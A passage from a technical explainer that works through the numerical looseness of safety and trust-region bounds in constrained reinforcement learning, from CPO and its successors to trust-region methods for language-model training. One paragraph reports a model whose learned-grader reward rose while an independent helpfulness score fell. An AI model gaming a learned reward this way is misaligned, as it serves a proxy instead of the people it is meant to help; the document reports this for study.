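The cost must also be smooth. In CPO's Circle tasks, the cost is 1 beyond a line and 0 before it, so its derivative is zero on both sides, and differentiating through the simulator would give no information about where the line is unless someone first smoothed the cost. Contacts with the ground cause a similar problem. Dai and colleagues found larger prediction errors for the running robot HalfCheetah than for a simple test function, and attributed them to poorer differentiability.

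They call ε "challenging to obtain in practice" and don't compute it. After each update, CGPO compares the error in its cost prediction with the distance between the actual cost and the limit. It shortens the next step if the error is too large relative to that distance or if the reward prediction was poor. If both predictions are good, the next step may be longer. This rule amounts to measuring the average curvature over the step just taken and assuming that the curvature over the next step will be similar.

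In critical phases of training, 6 per cent of CGPO's updates in Ant broke the constraint, compared with 25 per cent of CPO's. In Reacher, a robot-arm task, the shares were 14 and 31 per cent. Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to CGPO's accurate cost predictions. But CGPO drops the discounting and also replaces sampled gradients with computed ones, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dropping the discounting. CGPO also shortens its steps only after an update has gone wrong, so the first bad step in a newly dangerous region is as long as the last good one allowed.

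## What becomes of the inequality over thousands of language-model tokens?

Reinforcement learning for language models normally sets the discount factor γ to 1, so the factor 1/(1−γ) in CPO's bound has no finite value. The policy is the model, the state is the *context* (the prompt and every token written so far), and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A grader scores the response once it is complete, for example with 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. Trainers avoid discounting because it would shrink the score of a long response. With γ = 0.995, a correct answer of 4,096 tokens would earn about a billionth of its score.

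*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* adapts the bound to language models. The response length T becomes the effective horizon, and T(T−1) replaces γ/(1−γ)², as it did for short robot runs. But responses run to thousands of tokens, while the effective horizon in CPO's experiments was 200 steps. A language model also cannot recover from a deviation as a robot can. Two responses that differ in one token never reach the same context again, so bounds that rely on mixing don't help.

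The papers on this problem bound the error in a predicted reward, but the same algebra applies to a cost. Suppose a response has cost 1 if it breaks some rule and 0 if it doesn't. The cost return is then the share of responses that break the rule. The bounds limit the surrogate's error in both directions, so adding an error bound to the cost surrogate gives a ceiling on that share, which can't exceed 1 in any case.

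### Adding up the divergence before converting it

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compare the policy that wrote the responses with the policy in training. The two differ even before any update, because the software that generates text rounds numbers differently from the software that trains the model. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few specialised subnetworks, a rounding error can change which subnetworks are used. Li and colleagues give an example in which one program assigns a token a probability of 0.9 and the other assigns it 0.001.

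Let δ be the *largest* KL divergence between the two policies at any token in any context, in contrast to CPO's average. By Pinsker's inequality, the TV distance at each token is at most √(δ/2). For a score between 0 and 1, Li and colleagues bound the averaged advantage by twice that. The classical argument bounds the shift in contexts at token t by (t−1)·√(δ/2), one TV distance for each earlier token. Hölder's inequality supplies another factor of 2, and the sum over all tokens is

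Σ_t 2 · 2√(δ/2) · (t−1)·√(δ/2) = T(T−1)·δ

At T = 4,096 and δ = 0.0001 this comes to 1,677, for a score that cannot exceed 1.

Adding up per-step TV distances gives a loose bound when the old policy is itself random. Suppose the old policy tosses a fair coin at each step, and the new policy tosses one that lands heads 50.5 per cent of the time. The TV distance per toss is 0.005, so the classical argument bounds the distance over 100 tosses by 0.5. But the expected number of heads rises by only 0.5, while the count typically varies by about five through chance alone. The true TV distance between the two sequences is about 0.04.

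KL divergence adds up without this waste. The probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between two policies' probabilities is a sum over tokens. Averaging under the old policy gives the *chain rule*:

KL(old‖new) over the first t−1 tokens = the sum of the average KL(old‖new) at each of them ≤ (t−1)·δ

Applying Pinsker's inequality once, to the whole sequence, bounds the shift in contexts by √((t−1)δ/2). For the coins, the KL divergence is 0.00005 per toss and 0.005 for 100 tosses, which gives a TV distance of at most 0.05, close to the true 0.04. The shift now grows with the square root of the number of tokens. Summing as before gives

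4·√(δ/2) · Σ_t √((t−1)δ/2) ≤ (4/3)·T^(3/2)·δ

or 35.0 at the same settings.

Li and colleagues also derive a *Mixed* bound, which uses D, the KL divergence of the whole response. The context at any token is the opening part of a response, so the distribution of contexts cannot shift by more than √(D/2). The error is then at most 2T·√(δD). The bound helps when most tokens diverge far less than the worst one. Li and colleagues illustrate it with D = 0.01, an average of 0.0000024 per token, or about a fortieth of δ. If every token diverged by the full 0.0001, D would be 0.41 and the Mixed bound would be 52, worse than the earlier bound of 35.

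The next table gives their results for T = 4,096. The last column assumes that the TV distances are also known to be at most 0.005 at any token and 0.05 for the whole response. The capped version of the classical bound limits each TV distance to 1, its maximum possible value.

| Bound | Growth with T | From KL alone | With TV distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | T² | 1,677 | 839 |
| Classical, capped | T, once the cap applies | 113.8 | 79.9 |
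| Chain rule | T^(3/2) | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Mixed | T | 8.2 | 4.1 |

The improvement from 1,677 to 4.1 is a factor of about 409. Li and colleagues call the result non-vacuous, but every number in the table is above 1. An update would be guaranteed to raise the score only if the surrogate predicted a gain of more than 4.1, and the score cannot exceed 1. At these settings, the KL version of the Mixed bound falls below 1 only if the divergence of the whole response is under about 0.00015, or 0.00000004 per token.

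When scores lie between 0 and 1, the averaged advantage is at most the TV distance rather than twice that distance, so every entry in the table can be halved. The smallest becomes 2.0, which is still too large.

For a cost constraint, the same assumptions support a much better guarantee without using the surrogate. If the distributions of whole responses differ by a TV distance of 0.05, the expected value of any cost between 0 and 1 differs by at most 0.05. So if the old policy breaks the rule in 2 per cent of responses, the new one breaks it in at most 7 per cent. The Mixed bound allows an error of 4.1 in predicting a change that cannot exceed 0.05. Unlike CPO's guarantee, this one starts from the old policy's cost, so the increases could add up over many updates. It also gives no information about whether the reward improves.

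### Dropping whole responses

Trust Region Masking, the algorithm in Li and colleagues' paper, computes the KL divergence at every token of each sampled response. It leaves the entire response out of the update if the divergence exceeds a threshold at any token. The generating program stores its probabilities for the full vocabulary, so the calculation is exact and needs no extra run of the model.

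The theorem, however, requires the divergence to stay under δ in every context the old policy can reach, including those missing from the sample. Li and colleagues acknowledge that there is nothing to mask when this condition holds, and that when it fails, the algorithm drops some responses but the error bound no longer applies. Masking therefore tests the condition and protects against destructive updates. They recommend keeping the share of accepted responses above 70 per cent, although strictly even one rejected response shows that the condition is false.

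Another version, proved without the condition, subtracts three terms from the predicted gain: the share of rejected responses, the TV distance between whole responses, and a further error term for the accepted ones. With 30 per cent of responses rejected, the first term alone is 0.3.

Replacing the maximum with an average would not fix the theorem, because a context with a large divergence adds almost nothing to the average if it rarely occurs. The same is true of the rarely visited fork in CPO's trust region.

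Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on maths problems and tested it on the 2025 AIME, an American school competition. They compared masking with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), the standard algorithm, which limits the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each sampled token. Under PPO, the gap between the generating and training programs grew and the scores got worse. Masking kept training stable when it limited either the maximum KL divergence to 0.05 or the average to 0.001 per token. Looser limits of 0.1 on the maximum and 0.002 on the average worked only when both were applied.

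These thresholds are far from the values in the theoretical illustration. With a maximum of 0.05 and T = 4,096, the chain-rule bound is about 2,600, even with the cap on TV distance. An average of 0.001 per token adds up to 4.1 over 4,096 tokens, which is too large for Pinsker's inequality to rule out completely different response distributions. The experiment is evidence that filtering out badly mismatched responses helps, but the theorem does not explain why training was stable at those thresholds.

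### Limits on single tokens

Dropping a 4,096-token response because of one bad token discards a lot of data. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proposes DPPO, an algorithm that works token by token. When the divergence at a token exceeds a threshold, DPPO blocks any update that would move that token's probability further from its old value.

PPO also works token by token, but the ratio it checks is a poor guide to TV distance. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO blocks the update, although almost no probability has moved. Yet PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2 permits a drop from 0.99 to 0.80, where the ratio is 0.81, even though 0.19 of the probability has moved to other tokens. To save memory, DPPO's simplest version compares only the sampled token's probability under the old and new policies. This never overestimates the TV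 distance, but it may miss a large change among the other tokens.

The paper proves two bounds for scores of at most 1 in absolute value. The first is the classical one, 2T(T−1) times the square of the largest TV distance at any token. The second uses averages:

error ≤ 4 × the sum over all tokens of the average TV distance

The proof of this bound replaces the shift in the rest of the response with 1, the largest possible TV distance, which removes the second factor of T. If the TV distance is 0.005 at each of 4,096 tokens, the bound is 82, compared with 839 for the classical one. The average TV distance would have to be under 0.00006 per token to bring the bound below 1. The sum of the per-token TV distances also limits how far the distribution of whole responses can move, so for scores between 0 and 1 it caps the entire change in the expected score. The bound on the surrogate's error is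 four times that cap.

DPPO's larger experiments allowed responses of up to 16,384 tokens and mostly used a TV threshold of 0.2. Even if no token exceeded the threshold, the classical bound would be about 21 million.

The experiments still give a reason to limit divergence. In one test, the researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable algorithm should approach a perfect score. DPPO came close to one. Algorithms without a trust region collapsed, even at a learning rate of one millionth. Another algorithm also collapsed. It measured divergence from probabilities recomputed by the training program instead of those that had generated the responses. This agrees with the theory, which requires the old policy to be the one that produced the data.

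In a further test, the researchers traced the collapse to very few updates. They took an unstable algorithm and blocked only the updates that penalised a token whose probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more. These were at most 0.5 per cent of updates, but blocking them stabilised training. With a threshold of 0.8, training still collapsed.

In five larger comparisons, DPPO learned faster and more stably than GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt. But a trust region cannot correct errors in the score being optimized. When a second model graded the responses, DPPO's reward rose from 51 at step 150 to 70 at step 450, while its results on AlpacaEval, a separate test of helpfulness, got worse. A limit on a model-estimated cost would have the same weakness.

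### Do early tokens matter more?

Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, start from the classical bound's per-token terms, before they are summed. The coefficient of the TV distance at token t is proportional to T−t, the number of tokens still to come, because a deviation at one token can change every token after it. Their algorithm, CPPO (distinct from CPO), therefore limits deviation more tightly at early tokens.

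CPPO multiplies the TV distance at each token by a weight that falls steadily from 1 at the first token to 0.8 at the last. The weighted distance must stay below a threshold, which is 0.15 for most models in the paper, so the permitted distance rises from 0.15 to about 0.19 along the response. CPPO also limits the average weighted distance from the first token up to each later point in the response. For one model, that average may not exceed 0.015. If the early tokens bring the average up to this limit, the distances at later tokens must be smaller.

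Under these constraints, Mao and colleagues prove an error bound of

2T(T−1) × 0.15 × 0.015/0.8

for scores of at most 1, in place of 2T(T−1) × 0.15² for a uniform threshold. That is eight times smaller. For a response of 8,000 tokens it is still about 360,000, because the factor of T² remains. The theorem also assumes that both constraints actually hold, whereas the algorithm only blocks updates at tokens that break them. An update for one token changes the shared parameters and can move the probabilities at another.

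The argument for weighting tokens by the remaining length is weaker than it looks. It relies on a bound for the shift in the rest of the response that grows with every further token, but a TV distance cannot exceed 1. At a TV distance of 0.15 per token, the bound passes 1 after seven tokens. Once it is capped at 1, a token with 10 tokens after it has the same coefficient as one with 5,000. Li and colleagues derive an *Adaptive* bound that includes this cap and, at thresholds this loose, gives almost every position the same weight.

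In experiments, the model nevertheless learned less when Mao and colleagues assigned the same weights to tokens at random instead of in decreasing order. On the same 1.7-billion-parameter model, the weights and the budget each improved on DPPO, and the combination did best. The following table gives the average percentage of correct answers on the AIME competitions of 2024, 2025 and 2026 for four versions of Qwen3. TRM-Max and TRM-Avg are the two forms of Trust Region Masking.

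| Algorithm | 1.7B | 1.7B-Base | 8B-Base | 30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| TRM-Max | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| TRM-Avg | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

Mao and colleagues report each algorithm's best score during training, measured on the competition problems themselves, which inflates every score. The comparison between CPPO and DPPO is the most informative because both used the same divergence measure and the same basic threshold.

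TRM-Max, whose criterion is closest to the theorem's condition, did worst on the largest model. Response length may be part of the reason. If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, TRM-Max accepts 66 per cent of responses with 4,096 tokens but only 19 per cent of those with 16,384, which is roughly the limit for that model. Li and colleagues recognise this bias against long responses and propose criteria that average over the response.

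### The same saving for CPO

The chain rule also tightens CPO's bound, which uses discounting instead of a fixed length. The rule applies to robots because the environment's transition probabilities for a given action are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio and leave only the action probabilities.

Let k_i be the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, KL(old‖new), averaged over the states that the old policy visits at step i. By the chain rule, the divergence between the two policies' histories before step t is k_0 + … + k_{t−1}. The state at step t is part of what the history determines, together with the same random influences under both policies, so its distribution cannot diverge by more. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the TV distance between the two distributions of states at step t:

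TV_t ≤ √( ½·(k_0 + … + k_{t−1}) )

The discounted state distributions are weighted averages over all steps, so

‖d^{π′} − d^π‖₁ ≤ 2·(1−γ)·Σ_t γ^t·TV_t

Jensen's inequality allows the averaging to take place under the square root. There, k_i appears in the sum for every step after i, with a total weight of (1−γ)·(γ^{i+1} + γ^{i+2} + …) = γ^{i+1}. The weighted sum of the k_i is therefore γ/(1−γ) times the average KL divergence under d^π. If that average is at most δ,

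‖d^{π′} − d^π‖₁ ≤ 2·√( γδ/(2(1−γ)) ) = √( 2γδ/(1−γ) )

Substituting this into the first step of CPO's proof multiplies it by ε_C/(1−γ). If the new policy also satisfies the surrogate constraint, then

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + ε_C·√(2γδ)/(1−γ)^(3/2)

At γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, the coefficient of ε_C is 399 instead of 5,629. For any δ, the new overshoot term is smaller by a factor of √(γ/(1−γ)), about 14 here. The gain comes entirely from adding up the KL divergence over time before converting it to TV distance, so that the new proof converts only once. CPO's proof converts in each state and then adds up the effects over time.

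At CPO's usual radius, however, 399 is no real advance on the 400 that follows from capping the shift in visited states at 2. The new formula matters for smaller radii:

| KL radius δ | CPO's coefficient | Capped | Chain rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5,629 | 400 | 399 |
| 0.001 | 1,780 | 400 | 126 |
| 0.0001 | 563 | 400 | 40 |
| 0.00001 | 178 | 400 | 13 |

For the robot at the edge of the zone, the policies differ in only 5 per cent of visits, and the actual average divergence is about 0.0005. With that value in place of δ, CPO's formula gives an upper bound of 255 on the cost return, and the chain rule gives 27. The true cost return is 10.16.

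A designer who can tolerate an overshoot of 1 when ε_C is 1 could use a radius of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. That is 200 times the radius CPO's formula would require, but still far too small for practical training.

The exponent of 3/2 on the horizon cannot be reduced in a bound of this form. In the two-state chain with advantages of equal size and opposite sign, suppose the new policy moves to the second state with probability 0.005 per step. The average KL(old‖new) is then also about 0.005, and the surrogate's error is 71 per cent of the new bound's overshoot term. This share stays the same if the probability shrinks in proportion to 1−γ, so a bound with a lower power of the horizon would eventually fall below the true cost. This is consistent with Corollary 2 needing 1/(1−γ)², since that bound measures the policy change by TV distance.

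The new bound uses KL(old‖new), as TRPO does, while CPO's ideal update limits KL(new‖old). With CPO's direction, the chain rule requires averaging over the states that the new policy visits, and the inequality can fail if the average is over the old policy's states instead. Suppose the old policy leaves a starting state for good with probability 0.02 per step, and the new policy never leaves it. The old policy spends only a fifth of its discounted time there, so the average KL(new‖old) is about 0.004, and the formula would then limit the error to 254·ε_C. But the actual error is 320·ε_C if the averaged cost advantage is +0.001 in the starting state and −0.001 in the other state. Only a tiny policy change in the other state is needed to produce that value. KL(old‖new) is infinite in this example, so the correct version of the bound holds.

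Switching the direction of the constraint would cost CPO very little, since only the divergence check in the line search would have to change.

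## What do later safe-training algorithms guarantee instead?

Some of CPO's successors compute the update differently but keep CPO's violation bound. Others apply the same proof to a different measure of harm, and a few use a different proof. Several newer theorems guarantee a cost at or near the limit even at an effective horizon of 200, but they either require the policy to change very slowly or assume that the algorithm knows future costs accurately, which no algorithm does during training.

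### The same ceiling by another route

CPO's update has no solution when the trust region contains no policy under the limit. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020; a different group from the one behind CUP) avoids this by splitting the update in two. Its algorithm, PCPO, first takes a TRPO step to increase reward within the trust region, without accounting for cost. It then *projects* the result by moving to the nearest policy that satisfies the surrogate constraint, however far away that policy is.

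If the old policy is feasible and the projection measures distance by KL divergence, PCPO's Theorem 3.1 gives the same bound as Proposition 2, including the factor 1/(1−γ)². The projected policy satisfies the surrogate constraint by construction, so the proof only has to show that it is still inside the trust region. It is, because projecting onto a convex set that contains the old policy cannot move the new policy farther from the old one. For KL divergence, this argument also assumes that the divergence is the same in both directions, which is only nearly true for small steps, so the theorem is approximate.

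The projection's constraint also appears in the paper without the factor 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.995, that version would let a policy with a cost return of 8 and a limit of 10 move to a surrogate cost return of 408. The proof uses the correct form, so the omission is probably a misprint.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the worst case is tolerable if δ is small. Their experiments used a KL radius of 0.0001, a hundredth of CPO's, which lowers the coefficient of ε_C from 5,629 to 563 at γ = 0.995. With a limit of 10 and costs of at most 1 per step, the bound then becomes vacuous once ε_C reaches 0.34, rather than 0.034. However, guaranteeing an overshoot of at most 1 would still require ε_C to be below 0.0018.

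PCPO's new result is a ceiling for updates that start *above* the limit. Let v be the old policy's excess over the limit, and let m be the most that the linear model could lower the cost inside the trust region. Theorem 3.2 can then be written as

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ·(1 + v²/m²))·γ·ε_C/(1−γ)²

The added divergence, δv²/m², is the amount needed to bring the linear model's cost back to the limit in one step. The proof drops some terms as negligible, but in the quadratic model that PCPO solves, those terms are zero when the reward step does not lower the cost, and the two divergences add by Pythagoras's theorem.

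Suppose the old cost is 40, the limit is 10 and m is 2. The divergence can then be 226 times δ, which raises the coefficient of ε_C in PCPO's bound from 563 to about 8,460. CPO would take a recovery step, and its bound at the same radius would be 40 + 563·ε_C. PCPO's bound is about 10 + 8,460·ε_C, so for equal ε_C it is lower than CPO's only when ε_C is below about 0.004. PCPO's longer step would probably also have a larger ε_C.

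PCPO also omits the line search, which CPO uses to catch errors in its linear model before they raise the constraint cost. PCPO's theorems cover only projection by KL divergence. Projection by Euclidean distance between parameters satisfied the constraints better in the experiments, but it has no such guarantee.

Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, start from CPO's update but search over all policies, including those that no neural network of the chosen design can represent. For a feasible old policy, the best update then has an explicit formula:

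π*(a|s) = π_k(a|s)·exp( [A(s,a) − ν·A_C(s,a)]/λ ) / Z(s)

Here ν is the weight on cost relative to reward, λ controls how far the policy moves, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the robot at the edge of the zone, going forward and turning away have cost advantages of +2 and −1. Suppose their reward advantages are +6 and −3. With ν = 1 and λ = 21, the probability of going forward rises from 1/3 to 0.4. With ν = 3, the reward advantage and the weighted cost advantage cancel for both actions, so the robot's behaviour at the edge doesn't change.

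The policy π* satisfies both constraints, so Proposition 2 applies to it. However, the robot runs a network that the FOCOPS algorithm trains to approximate π*, rather than π* itself, so Zhang and colleagues call their bound approximate.

Imperfect imitation explains only part of the gap, because π* solves the update only when λ and ν have the right values. In practice, FOCOPS keeps λ fixed and adjusts ν gradually, as a Lagrangian method does, so the network may be imitating a policy that exceeds the cost limit. FOCOPS stops each update once the average KL divergence on the data passes δ, which roughly preserves one premise of Proposition 2, but it does not check the other premise, that the new policy's surrogate cost is under the limit. At an effective horizon of 200, FOCOPS and PCPO therefore guarantee no more than CPO does at the same radius, and they need extra assumptions to guarantee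 that much.

### The worst moment of an episode

A limit on total cost still allows a single very high cost in an episode whose other costs are low. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead limits the expected value of the largest cost in an episode. Its algorithm, SCPO, includes the largest cost so far in the state and counts only the amount by which each new cost exceeds it. If the costs are 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7, SCPO counts 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.2, which add up to the maximum, 0.7. Because the maximum is now written as a sum over steps, CPO's kind of proof applies to it.

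Let J_D be the expected largest cost, T the number of steps in an episode, and d̄^π(s) the expected number of visits to state s. The advantages Ā_D and their maximum ε_D now refer to the charges. SCPO's Theorem 1 gives

J_D(π′) − J_D(π) ≤ Σ_s d̄^π(s)·[ Ā_D(s) + 2T·ε_D·TV(s) ]

The visits add up to T, so the error term is 2T²·ε_D times the average TV distance. This term is still quadratic in the horizon, which is now the number of steps T instead of 1/(1−γ).

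SCPO then makes a choice that Achiam and colleagues rejected. It puts the penalty inside the constraint, requiring

J_D(π_k) + Σ_s d̄^{π_k}(s)·Ā_D(s) + 2T·ε_D·√(δ/2) ≤ w

where w is the limit. Its Proposition 1 therefore promises J_D(π_{k+1}) ≤ w, with no overshoot at all.

The step from TV distance to KL divergence in this proof has a gap. Jensen's inequality requires weights that sum to 1, but the weights d̄^π(s) sum to T, so the printed step is missing a factor of √T. The chain rule for KL divergence can repair the argument. If δ bounds the total KL(old‖new) over an episode, the old and new state distributions differ by at most √(δ/2) in TV distance at any step. The error is then at most 2(T−1)·ε_D·√(δ/2), which is slightly less than SCPO's penalty. SCPO bounds KL(new‖old), so it would have to reverse the direction of its KL constraint to use this argument.

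With that repair, the guarantee is informative at 200 steps, but it allows only small policy changes. At T = 200 and δ = 0.01, the penalty is 28·ε_D. Suppose each step costs either 0 or 1, so that J_D is the chance of at least one unsafe step in an episode. If that chance is now 4 per cent and the limit is 5 per cent, an update that leaves the surrogate unchanged needs an ε_D of at most 0.00035, which means it may not change the chance of an unsafe episode by more than 0.035 percentage points in any state. The algorithm would also need the value of ε_D, a maximum over all states, for every candidate policy.

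SCPO still limits only an expectation. According to Zhao and colleagues, no algorithm can guarantee a hard limit at every step during training without prior knowledge of how the environment behaves. The follow-up algorithm, ASCPO, aims for high probability instead. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, require

mean + k × variance ≤ w

for the largest cost in an episode. The justification is *Cantelli's inequality*, also called the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. For any distribution with variance σ², the chance of exceeding the mean by λ or more is at most σ²/(σ² + λ²). Setting λ = kσ² turns this into 1/(1 + k²σ²). The largest cost therefore stays within w with probability at least 1 − 1/(1 + k²ψ), where ψ is the smallest variance that any policy can have.

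The guaranteed confidence falls as the variance ψ shrinks, which is awkward because very safe policies tend to have little variance. If ψ is 0.01, a confidence of 95 per cent requires k to be about 44. If a policy never incurs a cost, ψ is zero and the guaranteed confidence is zero for every k. Multiplying k by the standard deviation instead of the variance would remove the problem, since Cantelli's inequality then gives a confidence of 1 − 1/(1 + k²) for every distribution.

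This inequality covers a policy whose mean and variance are known. For an update, ASCPO needs upper bounds on both before the robot runs the new policy, and bounding the mean alone raises the same problem that SCPO faced. In the two-state chain with no way back, the chance of ever incurring a cost grows with the square of the episode's length when the policy change is small. No bound that uses only ε_D and the average TV distance can avoid the factor T².

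### A limit on the chance of an expensive episode

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization*, use Cantelli's inequality for the total cost. They want the chance that an episode's total exceeds a cap ρ to be at most q. (A later version of the paper bears the title *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*.) If the total has mean μ, below the cap, and variance σ², it is enough that

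G = (1/q − 1)·σ² − (ρ − μ)² ≤ 0

For q = 0.02, the mean must lie at least seven standard deviations below the cap, whereas about two would be enough if the total followed a Gaussian distribution.

CPO's method needs a quantity that adds up over steps, and a variance does not. The algorithm therefore adds the cost accumulated so far to the state. The square of the total can then be split into one contribution per step, because each new cost adds its own square plus twice its product with the earlier total. Theorem 4.1 of the first version bounds G after an update:

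G(π_{k+1}) ≤ √(2δ)·γ/(1−γ)² · [ ε_G + (2ε_C/q)·( μ(π_k) + ε_C/(1−γ) ) ]

where ε_G is the counterpart of ε_C for the combined cost that the algorithm constrains. CPO's coefficient reappears in front, and the last term contains a third factor of the horizon. A small q raises the bound further.

At γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, with q = 0.02, ε_C = 0.2 and an old cost return of 8, the part of the bound without ε_G is already 5.4 million. A cost return between 0 and 200 has a variance of at most 10,000, so G cannot exceed 490,000. The bound is vacuous because it is at least eleven times this maximum.

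The later version adds a corollary about policies that *provably* break the limit, meaning that their mean and variance alone show that the failure rate is above q. Outside recovery steps, the new policy is not one of these if the standard deviation of its total cost is at least

√(1/q − 1)·√(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1−γ)²

This comes to 39,400·ε_C for the same settings. The standard deviation cannot exceed 100, so the corollary applies only if ε_C is at most 0.0025. The condition also becomes easier to satisfy as the costs vary more, which is a strange kind of reassurance because a wide spread only makes failure harder to prove.

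The experiments suggest that the margin of seven standard deviations matters more than the theorem. In two of the three tasks, every run violated the constraint by ending with G above zero, yet most of those runs kept their failure rate within 2 per cent. Cantelli's inequality allows for the worst distribution with a given mean and variance. The actual distributions were less extreme, so the margin was still large enough to keep failures that low in most of those runs.

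### Trust regions that contain only safe policies

C-TRPO, the algorithm of Milosevic and colleagues, changes how the trust region measures distance. It adds a *barrier* to the average KL divergence, a term that grows without limit as a policy approaches the cost limit. Let m_k be the old policy's margin below the limit, d − J_C(π_k), and let m be the candidate's margin. With a logarithmic barrier of weight β, the divergence is

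average KL + β·[ m_k/m − 1 − log(m_k/m) ]

The bracket is zero if the margin stays the same and grows to infinity as m shrinks to zero, so every policy within a finite distance of a safe policy is also safe.

With β = 1 and a radius of 0.01, one update can use up at most 13 per cent of the margin. If a robot's cost return is 8 and the limit is 10, one update could raise it to at most 8.26, and the next could use up at most 13 per cent of the remaining margin. If training starts from a safe policy, this exact update never violates the constraint, and the guarantee has no horizon factor.

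Applying it, however, requires the true cost return of every candidate policy before the robot has run any of them. Any algorithm given those returns could avoid violations by rejecting every policy over the limit, so the safety comes from having the returns in advance rather than from the margin the barrier leaves.

The version that runs replaces the candidate's cost return with the surrogate, as CPO does, and so brings back the error from the shift in states. The proof of Proposition 2 carries over. For the robot with a cost return of 8, C-TRPO keeps the surrogate under about 8.3, so the ceiling is roughly

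8.3 + 5,629·ε_C

compared with 10 + 5,629·ε_C for CPO. C-TRPO's ceiling is the lower one, by the part of the margin that the update has to leave unused, but at this horizon the difference is negligible beside the second term.

The unused margin is much more useful against errors of ordinary size. For the robot at the edge of the zone, the surrogate was 0.16 too low, and a reserve of 1.7 easily covers that. But the reserve shrinks as training brings the cost closer to the limit, and at a margin of 0.1 it would be less than 0.09. If an error carries the policy over the limit, the barrier is no longer defined, and C-TRPO takes recovery steps that only reduce cost.

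### Limits in every state

Chow and colleagues brought Lyapunov methods to these problems in 2018. These methods avoid the error from the shift in states by imposing a condition in every state. A *Lyapunov function* L assigns each state a budget for future cost. Suppose that under the new policy the expected immediate cost plus γ times the next state's budget never exceeds the current state's budget. Then the expected future cost from any state is at most that state's budget. The proof uses the same cancellation as the proof of the performance-difference identity.

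The simplest budget is the old policy's expected future cost in each state plus the unused allowance, d − J_C(π_k). The condition then becomes

Ā_C(s) ≤ (1−γ)·[ d − J_C(π_k) ] in every state s

and the identity gives J_C(π′) ≤ d, whichever states the new policy visits. There is no extra term and no trust region.

The condition is very strict at a long horizon. With an old cost return of 8, a limit of 10 and γ = 0.995, the averaged cost advantage may not exceed 0.01 in any state. The robot at the edge could raise its probability of going forward only from 0.333 to 0.337, about a twentieth of the increase that its true cost would permit. The simple budget treats the edge as if the robot spent all its time there, although the edge accounts for about 5 per cent of visits. More elaborate budgets can vary by state.

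Later papers describe the Lyapunov guarantee differently. Zhang and colleagues write that it ensures constraint satisfaction during training, while Yang and colleagues say that a version which projects the network's parameters has no provable guarantee. Both can be right, because the exact condition guarantees safety but a network satisfies it only approximately. The approximation error raises the ceiling in proportion to the horizon. With a horizon of 200, if the averaged advantage can be 0.01 higher than estimated in every state, the ceiling rises by 0.01 × 200 = 2.

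According to *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025), Lyapunov guarantees depend on conditions including accurate cost predictions, local linear approximations and a well-behaved backup policy. The paper also criticises trust-region methods because the accuracy of their bounds depends heavily on the size of the trust region, and because they give no formal guarantee that an update is safe, even late in training. The second objection is more serious, because nothing in Proposition 2 improves with experience and its coefficient is the same for every update.

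The ProSh algorithm places a *shield* between the policy and the robot. The shield keeps a running budget of expected future cost, which starts at the limit d. The policy proposes a probability and a share of the budget for each action. A learned *backup critic* estimates the least future cost achievable after each action, and the action's share must be at least that estimate. If the average share under the proposed probabilities exceeds the budget, the shield shifts probability to the action with the lowest estimated cost until the average is within the budget.

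Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the remaining budget is 0.5 and the policy always chooses an action with an unavoidable future cost of 1. If another action has zero cost, ProSh's shield substitutes that action half of the time. A traditional shield would always block the risky action, losing reward that the policy could earn within the limit. After each action, ProSh adjusts the budget to the next state, making it larger where the critic predicts a higher unavoidable cost. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that shielding does not rule out the best policy in a deterministic environment.

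ProSh's bound on expected cost depends only on the accuracy of the backup critic. It has no term for the divergence between policies, so it holds however quickly the policy changes between updates. With a perfect critic, the guarantee is informative at any horizon.

An imperfect critic brings back one factor of the horizon, as in Lyapunov methods, because the shield uses the critic at every step. If each action leads to 0.01 more cost than the critic predicts, the excess adds up to 2 over an effective horizon of 200. The critic's accuracy is also measured by its largest error over all states and actions, so rare states matter as much for ProSh as for ε_C. For example, the critic would have almost no data on the bad branch of the rarely visited fork, so the shield could let the robot take that branch.
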